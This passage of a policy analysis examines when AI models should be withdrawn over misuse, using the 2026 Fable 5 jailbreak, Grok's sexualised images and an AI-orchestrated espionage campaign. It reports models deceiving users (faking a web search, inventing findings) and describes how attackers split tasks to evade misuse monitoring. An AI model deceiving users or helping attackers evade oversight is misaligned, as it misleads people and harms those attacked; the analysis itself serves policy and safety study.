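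A forecast that is off by up to a factor of ten is good enough to spot a coming problem, but not to decide whether a model is just above or just below a threshold. The method also assumes that requests after release are of the same kind as those in the test, which is false when attackers reword their requests after each refusal. The forecast covers only how the model responds, so a developer who wants a misuse rate still has to estimate how many people will send such requests. Jones and colleagues suggest also running the method on live traffic to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. This would suit withdrawal decisions better than a single forecast before launch, and it would reduce the problem of changing requests.

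OpenAI has tried a more direct approach. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next response. An automated grader checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and deceiving the user. The team later compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release.

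Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. The worst was 21 times too low. The team predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and later found this in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

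These rates measure how often the model misbehaves, not how often users misuse it. The two differ because a model can refuse a harmful request or deceive a user who asked for something harmless. The data also left out OpenAI's API and its coding tool Codex, where most automated attacks would probably run.

Very rare events still cannot be detected reliably. The team set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 0.003% of conversations, the limit that the rule of three gives for a sample of 100,000. In a model with 100 million conversations a week, 3,000 cases a week could go unnoticed. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen ten times a week, but a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one. The team suggests sampling more of the conversations where trouble is likely and then correcting for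 the bias.

Williams and colleagues also found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from updates OpenAI made during those weeks. Still, anyone considering withdrawing a model because its rate passed a limit in one week should first check how much that rate normally varies.

### Grok's images in January 2026

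Outsiders can sometimes measure misuse without the developer's help. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, so anyone could collect and count them. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports the newspaper's own estimate and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. The nonprofit AI Forensics published an earlier sample.

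| Who counted | Images examined | Dates | What they counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, in *Grok Unleashed*, for AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

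CCDH drew its 20,000 images at random from about 4.6 million. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That scales up to about 3 million images, with a sampling error of only about 1% because the sample is so large. The group also identified 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. With so few cases, the sampling error is proportionally larger, and the true number could plausibly be from 19,000 to 28,000.

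Detector error was also a much smaller problem than it would be for rare misuse. If CCDH's AI-assisted classification caught 95% of sexualised images and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, correcting for those errors would only raise the result from 65% to 67%. The estimate for children is more sensitive to such errors, because a detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of images could produce about 100 false cases. But 101 images are few enough for people to check each one.

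The choice of definition affected the estimates most. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so some of its 3 million images may show people who were happy to appear that way. The New York Times counted only women and chose a cautious estimate, which gave 1.8 million. Neither definition depends on whether the person in the photograph had consented, although lack of consent is much of what makes such an image abusive. Even so, every estimate implies an enormous amount of abuse, which would not be rare under any reasonable definition.

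The case also shows why a threshold may need to limit the number of harmful uses as well as their share. Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. If the share of abusive images had stayed the same, their number would still have grown 14-fold, and a threshold based only on that share would not have captured the increase.

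Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had all opened investigations before CCDH and the New York Times published the largest estimates on 22 January. AI Forensics published figures on 5 January, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported two days later that a researcher had counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day. It is unclear whether these counts influenced any government. Officials could also see the images for themselves, and victims were complaining in public.

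X responded on 8 January by limiting image creation to paying users. About a week later, it said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. The model stayed online, and users of Grok's separate app and website could still generate sexual images in private. Outsiders could not sample those images, so a fall in the public count doesn't show how much of the abuse stopped and how much moved to the app and website.

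### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Sampling would have been much less useful in the case Anthropic disclosed two months earlier. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

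The group split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and lied about who it was. A reviewer who read a random conversation from the campaign would probably have called it ordinary security work. If the campaign took up 10,000 of 100 million conversations in a week, it would account for 0.01% of use, ten times the misuse rate in the earlier example, but it would add almost nothing to the measured rate.

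Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because it went on for so long. Its investigators then spent ten days working out the full extent, banning accounts as they identified them. The company notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and improved its cyber classifiers, but did not withdraw the model.

Banning accounts was a reasonable response to one group whose accounts investigators could trace. It would work less well against many unrelated attackers using the same method. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the group's method had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. A threshold based on the share of conversations that were harmful would not have helped in either case unless the detector could link conversations.

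Even the number of attacks is an imperfect guide to harm. During the campaign, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Estimating expected harm from such counts is a separate problem.

The evidence is also weaker than for Grok in one respect, because every figure comes from Anthropic, the only party that could see the traffic. Outsiders could not draw their own sample the way CCDH did with Grok's public posts.

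### Keeping records for monitoring

A developer can link conversations only if it keeps them. The 30-day retention rule that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 mainly affected businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which the developer deletes requests and answers once it has processed them. The Next Web reported that the rule overrode those agreements. The rule made little difference to consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

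Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody at the company can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

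Stored records are especially useful when somebody reports a jailbreak, because the developer can search them for earlier uses of the technique. When Amazon reported its bypass, Fable 5 had been public for only a few days, so the retention period covered the model's entire history. A search might have supplied evidence of actual misuse, or some evidence of its absence, and the argument in June had neither. Anthropic did not say in its 30 June announcement whether it had run one.

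Businesses in regulated industries objected to the rule. OpenAI instead kept its zero-retention option, although it acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) that some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions. It is testing a system that looks for such patterns without showing OpenAI the conversations. The system sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

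Anthropic moved in the same direction in September 2026, when its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced that eligible businesses would be able to store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems will still scan the data, but flags will go to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

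This arrangement should work well when an outsider has stolen a customer's credentials, since the customer will want to know. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, though that is unlikely for the large, regulated companies Anthropic designed it for. It also makes the misuse rate harder to calculate, because the customer's staff will decide which flags are real. Unless they share the results, Anthropic won't know *v* for that part of its traffic.

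### What developers publish about misuse

Anthropic publishes counts of its enforcement actions. It reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The drop might mean that fewer people misused Claude, that the detectors missed more of them, or that the company changed its enforcement. The counts also cover bans for breaking any of its policies, including its limits on which countries may use Claude, so many banned users may have done nothing harmful.

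Appeals give a rough indication of how often bans are mistaken. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11%. The increase suggests that its systems were making more mistakes, though it could also mean that more wrongly banned users appealed or that the company became more lenient. The share of appealed bans overturned can't replace the false-alarm rate, *f*, in the correction formula, because it covers only people who appealed a ban, while *f* covers all harmless use.

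Anthropic's threat reports give much more detail about individual cases, but the company says that it chose the most notable ones and that they are not typical. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI publishes similar case studies and uses both automated systems and human reviewers to find misuse. Such reports show what attackers can do with a model, but they can't show how common misuse is.

None of this gives a misuse rate. The enforcement counts omit the total number of accounts or conversations and the detectors' error rates, and they don't separate one model from another. OpenAI came closest when Williams and colleagues published predicted and observed rates for specific kinds of misbehaviour, but those rates cover the model's conduct rather than its users', and only in part of ChatGPT's traffic.

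Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, since publishing exactly which attacks a detector misses would help attackers. But without describing any attacks, a developer could publish the unit it counts, the total number of uses, the size of its random samples, the share of flags that reviewers confirm, and an overall estimate of how much its detector misses. Regulators would need at least that much to check whether a model had crossed a misuse threshold, and they could ask for the more sensitive details in confidence.

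## The case for withdrawing a model when a bypass is demonstrated

Developers publish too little for outsiders to estimate a misuse rate, and Fable 5 had almost no misuse record when Amazon reported a bypass. A rule that withdraws a model once a bypass is demonstrated doesn't need misuse data, only a reproducible failure of the safeguards. Officials defended the June 2026 order in short, mostly anonymous remarks, but those remarks contain most of a serious argument for such a rule.

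### Safeguards as the condition of release

Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public, while keeping Mythos 5 for vetted partners, only because Fable 5 had stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that these layered safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. Without them, by Anthropic's reasoning, the public would have something close to Mythos 5. If someone shows that the safeguards don't hold, the justification for the release is gone, and the developer should have to provide a new one before it continues selling the model.

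One administration official complained that Anthropic had released the model despite knowing a jailbreak could happen, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

But Anthropic had claimed only that jailbreaks would be either narrow or very expensive to find, and that monitoring would help it stop successful attacks quickly. A narrow bypass is consistent with that claim. Mowshowitz makes this point in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, describing Amazon's discovery as the type of jailbreak Anthropic had warned about. A universal jailbreak that was cheap to find, however, would contradict the claim on which the release depended.

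Supporters of withdrawing a model after any demonstrated bypass can answer that a developer shouldn't be able to excuse a failure by predicting it. A company that writes its own release conditions can make them so loose that no bypass would ever breach them. This is a good reason to have someone outside the company agree to the conditions before launch, but it doesn't follow that every bypass should lead to withdrawal.

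It is unclear whether Anthropic and the government had agreed on any conditions for Fable 5. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official said the company had not taken requests to fix problems seriously enough, given the expectations set before launch. Neither side has said whether those expectations covered narrow jailbreaks.

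### Evidence that outsiders can check

An independent tester with access to the model can check a demonstrated jailbreak by running the prompts and comparing the answers. Outsiders cannot check a misuse rate this way, because it depends on private conversations and on a detector whose error rates only the developer can measure. If withdrawal requires measured misuse, the main evidence for withdrawing a model comes from the company that would lose the product.

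The demonstration seems to have made officials confident. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relays a Politico report that Amodei's arguments left them "unmoved" because they felt they had "proof". The officials had good evidence that a bypass existed, and Anthropic did not deny that the technique worked. To show that the bypass was dangerous, they also needed to know how much capability it gave an attacker. Outsiders can test that too, but it takes longer than repeating a few prompts.

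Hardly anyone outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government could check the evidence in June. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *When a Jailbreak Becomes a National-Security Event* criticizes the government for acting on an informal claim rather than a published, reproducible exploit. That somewhat understates the evidence, given Amazon's written report, but the public still couldn't judge whether the order was justified.

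Withdrawal also makes a reported bypass harder to check, because researchers can't run prompts on an offline model. Publishing the prompts before withdrawal would let attackers use them. A workable rule would therefore rely on a small group of trusted testers who keep their access after the model goes offline. They would also need to test the same version of the classifiers as the original researchers.

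### Waiting for measured misuse

Competent attackers hide what they are doing, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. If a developer must measure misuse before withdrawing a model, somebody usually has to suffer harm first, and the developer has to notice it.

A developer that waits for measured misuse may act only after serious harm has begun. In Anthropic's early plans for responding to jailbreaks, its example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banking systems. The company promised to begin deploying preliminary protections immediately after confirming the severity. A supporter of withdrawing a model when a bypass is demonstrated would say that the company should act before such an attack begins.

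A mistaken withdrawal is also easier to reverse than a mistaken decision to keep a model available. Anthropic restored Fable 5 after 19 days, but nobody can recover a secret once a foreign intelligence service has copied it. When the evidence is uncertain, it therefore makes sense to err toward withdrawal.

Withdrawal can also cause permanent harm. Defenders who lose a model for three weeks may miss a flaw that an attacker then exploits. In the open letter Kahn quotes, security professionals called it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without a good reason while adversaries were advancing quickly.

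In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official argued more specifically that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. A short delay can help if defenders use it to fix flaws that attackers could otherwise find with the model. But the order also led Anthropic to take offline Mythos 5, the model defenders were using to find such flaws. The argument supports keeping Fable 5 from the public for a while, but it poorly justifies the order as written. The argument would also have applied if nobody had found a jailbreak.

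Attackers' secrecy also weakens the demonstrated-bypass trigger. An attacker who finds a jailbreak will use it quietly instead of demonstrating it to the government. The trigger protects the public only if honest researchers find the same jailbreak and report it, so its value depends heavily on whether the rule encourages them to look.

### The incentive to invest before launch

A developer pays for its own safeguards, but other people suffer much of the harm when those safeguards fail, so the developer may spend too little on them. The threat of withdrawal makes failure more expensive for the developer and gives it a reason to test more thoroughly before launch.

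Suppose withdrawing a model would cost a company $200 million, and spending another $20 million on testing and repairs would reduce the chance of a qualifying bypass from 40% to 20%. The spending would reduce the expected cost of withdrawal by $40 million, so it would be worthwhile even if the company cared only about profit.

The strictest version of the rule, in which any jailbreak counts, largely removes this incentive because the company can expect to fail whatever it does. The same $20 million might reduce the chance of failure from 100% to 99%, which would save only $2 million. The company would do better to spend the money on something else or not release the model. A trigger encourages investment in safeguards only if a developer that invests heavily has a realistic chance of passing.

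Developers also have other reasons to invest in safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. No published rule then made a jailbreak grounds for withdrawal. Concern about harm and the need to justify the release were apparently enough for Anthropic, though a company with worse safeguards might need more pressure.

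### A dangerous model and a trivial bypass

In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya sets out critics' charge that Anthropic contradicted itself. Anthropic had described its Mythos-class models as exceptionally dangerous, then dismissed the bypass, saying that other public models could do the same things. The firm argues that if this was true, the warnings were inflated, and if it was not, Anthropic had not satisfactorily explained why it released the model at all.

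The reply is that the warnings were about the model without its safeguards, while the comparison with other models was about what Fable 5 did after Amazon's bypass. Anthropic makes this distinction in its June post, which calls Mythos 5 uniquely attractive to malicious actors but says that Fable 5 offers no unique offensive capabilities because of its safeguards. A narrow bypass of a very dangerous model may expose only a trivial ability. *Alexa, Cancel the Future*, in the newsletter exploringchatgpt, found the change in Anthropic's emphasis suspiciously convenient but allowed that both claims might be technically true.

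This reply answers the charge of contradiction if the bypass was narrow. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If that is true, the reply fails, because the bypassed Fable 5 would have been as dangerous as the model Anthropic had warned about. The public descriptions of Amazon's report don't support Fox's claim, but nobody has published the harder test that would settle the question.

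Some of Anthropic's defenders argued in the open letter that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic could not consistently adopt this argument, because it says that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. If the signatories are right, even a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would matter less than Anthropic's warnings implied. But if Anthropic is right, such a failure would be very serious, and the company's reply to Mishcon de Reya would support withdrawal.

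### Why every current model would fail a strict rule

The strictest rule would require developers to withdraw every frontier model now on the market. Herrera and Nolan report that many security experts know of no technical fix that would prevent all jailbreaks. Moussouris, writing for Luta Security, pointed out that other American models had fewer guardrails than Fable 5 and had, or would soon have, almost all of its capabilities.

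Officials limited the rule to models at or above the level of Mythos, which makes it almost equivalent to a ban on those models. 0DIN found that 11 old jailbreaks still worked on Fable 5 at launch, and any one of them would have been enough to require withdrawing the model.

Someone could reasonably support such a ban. If developers can't secure a model of this kind, perhaps they should offer it only to vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. But the decision would then depend on the model's capability, and testing for bypasses would add almost nothing because everyone would already know the result. The government should openly defend that policy as a limit on releasing capable models.

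The policy would also be awkward for the Trump administration. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the White House had recently issued an executive order explicitly barring mandatory government licensing of AI models. Critics said the export controls created a licensing system anyway.

### A veto for competitors and officials

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban* notes that the company also sells competing AI products and has invested in rival companies. If a reported bypass is enough to take a model offline, a competitor can get a successful product removed by paying a few researchers to find a bypass. FAR.AI's cost estimates suggest that even a universal jailbreak can be cheap by corporate standards.

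There is no good public evidence that Amazon wanted this outcome. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy expected his comments to lead to export controls, which hurt a company Amazon partly owns. But a withdrawal rule also has to work when the person reporting a bypass has worse motives.

A reproducible demonstration is valid even if the person reporting it has a bad motive. Rivals are useful testers because they employ capable researchers and have a reason to look for serious flaws. The better safeguard is to let anyone report a bypass but have an independent body repeat the test and decide whether to withdraw the model. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes a comparison with sport, where the referee can't also play for one of the teams. Applying the same rule to every developer would also help, because a company that used it against a rival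 could have it used against its own models.

Independent testing doesn't prevent selective enforcement. If every model has a qualifying bypass, a strict trigger would let the government choose which companies to punish and cite a real flaw each time, which would make abuse hard to prove. According to The Decoder, one unnamed source suggested to Axios that the escalation in June may have had less to do with the security risk than with the government's wider relationship with Anthropic, though this is one person's interpretation.

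### The effect on finding and reporting flaws

Security research depends on people reporting what they find. In ordinary software, a researcher who reports a flaw can usually expect the company to fix it while customers keep using the product. Under a strict trigger, the same report could cause hundreds of millions of people to lose a tool, perhaps including colleagues who use it for defence. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, and that others regretted never getting to use Fable 5. These are only jokes and complaints, but they suggest how reporting a flaw could hurt a researcher's standing with colleagues.

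The developer's incentives could change even more. Suppose its red team finds and repairs 50 jailbreaks a year. If each discovery could force a withdrawal, the company would have a reason to search less, avoid writing down results or describe serious findings as minor. Attackers would keep searching, so the public would be less safe even though fewer jailbreaks were known.

A strict rule would also enable extortion. Someone with a working jailbreak could threaten to demonstrate it unless the developer paid, and the threat would be worth far more than the jailbreak if the developer expected to have to withdraw the model.

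After the June order, Anthropic widened its search by opening its HackerOne programme to outside researchers. This is some evidence that one withdrawal doesn't silence researchers. But Anthropic was trying to restore its relationship with the government, and nobody had told it that every future report would lead to another shutdown. A permanent rule could have a different effect.

A government could reduce the problem by exempting flaws that a developer finds, reports and repairs promptly. It could also penalise concealment, although concealment is hard to detect if the developer never looks for flaws. Requiring developers to fund outside testing would help, because they would no longer control how hard people searched.

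### Where users and attackers go instead

Withdrawing a model doesn't remove the demand for it. Adam Gleave, chief executive of FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". If a government withdraws a well-defended model and leaves others available that are easier to misuse, some users will move to those.

In a second post about the order, Luta Security argues that adversaries kept using GPT-5.5 and other capable models while Fable 5 was offline. This is plausible, but the post doesn't measure how attackers' behaviour changed. Legitimate customers also had reasons to consider alternatives. Mishcon de Reya advised businesses to review their dependence on American AI providers, and IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that investors feared the freeze would help Chinese open-source developers catch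 up. Developers may be unable to monitor customers who move to open-weight models.

The strength of this objection depends on capability gain, meaning what attackers can do with the bypassed model that they can't do with others. If there is no gain, withdrawal does little more than inconvenience them, but if the bypass unlocks abilities found nowhere else, attackers who switch models lose something important. The objection is therefore a strong argument against withdrawing Fable 5 over the tasks in Amazon's report, but a weak one against withdrawing a model whose bypass gives anyone the full abilities of Mythos 5.

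### Narrower versions of the trigger

A government could still act on demonstrated jailbreaks but try to avoid these problems with a narrower rule. It could count only universal jailbreaks, set a minimum severity, or require withdrawal only if the developer fails to repair the flaw in time.

| Objection | Universal jailbreaks only | Minimum severity | Only if no fix arrives in time |
|---|---|---|---|
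| Every current model would fail | Partly answered | Largely answered if the minimum is high | Answered only if developers can repair flaws quickly |
| Competitors gain a veto | Partly answered, since the required finding is harder | Partly answered, but disputes move to the score | Largely answered for flaws that developers can fix |
| People have less reason to find or report flaws | Remains for the worst flaws | Remains for the worst flaws | Largely answered for flaws that developers can fix |
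| Users move to worse-defended models | Remains | Largely answered if capability gain is required | Partly answered, since withdrawals are rarer |

Counting only universal jailbreaks fits the argument about release conditions, because one that took little effort would contradict Anthropic's stated reason for releasing Fable 5. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed FAR.AI's search, so this version of the rule at least rewards better safeguards. But Anthropic expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually, and somebody has already found one for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule would also ignore a narrow jailbreak that revealed a single catastrophic flaw, but count a universal jailbreak of a weak model that gave attackers nothing new.

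Requiring a minimum severity handles both of those cases better, provided that a bypass can't qualify without a substantial capability gain. But the result depends on who does the scoring. In June, Anthropic would have scored the capability gain as zero, while officials who believed that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities would have scored it near the maximum. An independent tester could settle such a dispute, but probably not in a day.

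Both versions also concentrate the penalty on the most dangerous flaws, which are the ones the public most needs developers to find. A developer could report a minor jailbreak without fear, but might have to withdraw the model after reporting a severe universal one.

A repair deadline reduces that penalty, because a developer that finds a severe flaw and fixes it in time keeps its model online. It also limits what a competitor can achieve by reporting a flaw, although a stream of reports could still keep a developer's engineers busy. The fix-or-remove demand in June was similar, but its 90-minute deadline left no time for a repair. With a 30-day deadline, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 online throughout.

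Attackers may use the bypass while the developer works to meet the deadline. A rushed developer might also block only the reported wording, or widen the safety margin so much that the model becomes much less useful to legitimate users. The rule would have to require that a repair stop related techniques as well as the original one, and limit how many harmless requests the developer may block to achieve this.

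Combining the three versions works better than choosing one. A bypass would count if an independent tester confirmed a large capability gain and either a universal jailbreak or a single output dangerous enough to matter by itself. The developer would then have a fixed time to repair it, with less time for more severe flaws and almost none for a public jailbreak that anyone could use to attack critical systems. On the public evidence, Amazon's bypass would not have met the requirement for a large capability gain. If the harder test had shown such a gain, officials would still have had to show that the bypass was universal or that one of its outputs was that dangerous.

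## The case for thresholds set on misuse rates and expected harm

The narrowest version of the demonstrated-bypass trigger counts a bypass only if it gives attackers a large capability gain. Supporters of a measured-misuse threshold go further. They argue that every model's safeguards have flaws, so demonstrating one is weak evidence that the public is worse off. In their view, a developer or government should withdraw a model when the harm it adds exceeds the harm of withdrawing it, and should otherwise leave it available and keep repairing it.

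Anthropic made half of this argument in June, when it said that Amazon's bypass gave attackers nothing new. In their public statements, neither the company nor the government estimated how much harm Fable 5 was adding or what would be lost by withdrawing it.

### Counting the harm a model adds

A simple formula gives the expected harm that misuse of a model adds over a given period:

*H* = *M* × (*p* − *p*₀) × *L*

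Here *M* is the number of successful misuses, *p* is the chance that each one leads to harm, *p*₀ is the chance that the same person would have caused that harm with other tools, and *L* is the size of the loss. The difference *p* − *p*₀ is the added chance of harm per misuse. Suppose an intruder has a 3% chance of causing a $1 million loss with a jailbroken model and would have had a 2% chance with other tools. Each misuse then adds $10,000 of expected harm. Ignoring the other tools would triple the figure to $30,000.

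If a jailbreak adds no capability, *p* equals *p*₀ and the added harm is zero, however many people use it. By this formula, Amazon's bypass was no reason to withdraw Fable 5, provided the results of Anthropic's retests also hold for the harder tasks attackers would try.

The formula assumes that the same people would have attacked anyway, but a model can also attract new attackers or let each one attack more often. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a fuller version in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, once with AI and once without. They then add up the differences between the two results across all attack types.

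For example, suppose criminals would make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, and 2% would succeed, each causing $1 million in losses, for a total of $20 million. With the model, they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, for a total of $45 million, so the model adds $25 million in losses. Someone who applied the higher success rate only to the original 1,000 attempts would estimate the added losses at $10 million, less than half the actual increase.

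Anterola and colleagues then multiply the result by a factor for who can use the model. The factor is 1 for public access, less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and can be more than 1 for open weights. This lets a decision-maker compare withdrawal with milder measures. If limiting a model to vetted users reduced the factor to 0.1, it would prevent 90% of the added harm, and the remaining 10% would have to justify full withdrawal.

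### What a withdrawal costs

The comparison also includes what people lose when the model goes offline. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, but it did not estimate what they would lose. Even tiny losses would add up. If 200 million people each lost one cent's worth of value a week, the total loss would be $2 million a week.

When a model is withdrawn, users lose only the difference between it and the best alternative, plus the trouble of switching. The availability of other models therefore lowers the estimated benefit of keeping the model deployed as well as the estimated harm. Anthropic's statement of 12 June described the ability shown in Amazon's demonstration as widely available from other models and used by defenders every day. If both claims are true, defenders could have switched to another model for that work and lost little.

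Withdrawing Fable 5 would hurt defenders more on tasks it does better than other models, but attackers would also gain the most from a bypass on those tasks. A developer that counts its model's advantage over other models when estimating benefits should also count it when estimating harm. Anthropic could fairly reply that Fable 5's largest benefits were outside security, where its classifiers rarely intervened and a jailbreak made no difference.

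Withdrawing a model also does some harm to security. Suppose defenders find 100 fewer flaws while the model is offline, and each missed flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $10 million breach. That adds $1 million of expected harm, which should be weighed against the harm from attacks that the withdrawal prevents.

Withdrawal makes sense, on this view, if it would prevent more harm than it causes in the time a repair takes, and if no milder measure would do nearly as well. But some effects are hard to express in money, such as businesses' loss of confidence in a product that can suddenly disappear. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions that involve high uncertainty or harms that nobody can quantify.

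### When the misuse rate and expected harm disagree

Two hypothetical cases show why it matters whether a threshold limits the misuse rate or expected harm. In one, attackers succeed with narrow bypasses thousands of times a week, and each success slightly raises the chance of a moderate loss. In the other, attackers very rarely succeed with a universal bypass, but a single success could contribute to a catastrophe.

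| | Narrow bypasses | Universal bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Successful misuses | 5,000 a week | 1 every 50 weeks |
| Added chance of a loss per misuse | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Size of the loss | $1 million | $100 billion |
| Expected harm per misuse | $10 | $100 million |
| Expected harm per week | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Successful misuses in a typical week | 5,000 | 0 |
| Average time between losses | 20 weeks | 50,000 weeks |

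The universal bypass has 40 times the expected harm of the narrow ones, although attackers succeed with the narrow ones 250,000 times as often. A rule that withdrew a model after 1,000 successful misuses in a week would remove the model with the narrow bypasses and keep the more dangerous one. Lowering the limit wouldn't help, because the universal bypass produces no successful misuse in 98% of weeks and has a 35% chance of producing none in a whole year.

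The developer could check its estimate for the narrow bypasses against experience, since they would cause two or three $1 million losses a year. It could not do this for the universal bypass, which would cause a loss about once in 1,000 years, so any estimate of that risk has to come from a model of how the attack would work.

A plain misuse rate is still useful when harm is common and similar in size across cases. The sexualised images that Grok produced in January 2026 are an example. Making and posting an abusive image directly harms the person in it, so no one has to estimate the probability of a later event. For hacking and biological weapons, each misuse has to be weighted by how much harm it could do.

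### From red-team results to a risk limit

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that rest on a model's inability to do something dangerous from those that rest on measures to control its use. Fable 5 needed the second kind because, without its safeguards, it had the same abilities as Mythos 5.

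*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could build a safety case. The developer has to show that its model, with safeguards in place, adds less expected harm than a set limit, *T*. The example covers novices, defined as people with little experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend.

The developer first has experts write requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each tester completes and how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Graders compare each answer with the one an unprotected model would give. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the total to estimate how long an attack would take.

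Next, the developer estimates how many people would give up because of the delay. This requires experts to judge how many people attempt such an attack each year, how long they are willing to spend on it, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do. The added harm is

*U* = *a* × *D* × (*P* − *P*₀)

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage per success, and *P* and *P*₀ are the average chances of success with the safeguarded model and without any model. The averages take into account that some attackers would persist for longer than others.

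In an example with invented numbers, 20 people a year attempt an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage, and anyone who finishes the preparations has a 10% chance of success.

| | Time to prepare | Attackers willing to spend that long | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 300 days | 1% | $20 million |
| Model without safeguards | 30 days | 40% | $800 million |
| Model with safeguards | 90 days | 5% | $100 million |

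The safeguards add 60 days of work, enough to make most of the attackers give up. The safeguarded model adds $80 million of harm a year to the $20 million that would have happened anyway. If the threshold *T* is $100 million, the developer can release the model. But if someone publishes a universal jailbreak that removes the extra work, the added harm will rise towards $780 million a year and the safety case will fail.

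Clymer and colleagues therefore have red-teamers keep looking for jailbreaks after release, including on social media and black markets, and the developer updates its estimate with what they find. If the estimate is heading above *T*, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Ongoing testing solves a problem with one-off measurements of attack difficulty, which become outdated as soon as someone publishes an easier method.

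The paper allows a month because an attack of this kind takes time to prepare, so risk doesn't jump as soon as a jailbreak appears. In one of its simulations, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, and risk passes the limit three months later. The parameters are only examples, but a developer could run the same simulation with its own figures to decide how quickly it must act.

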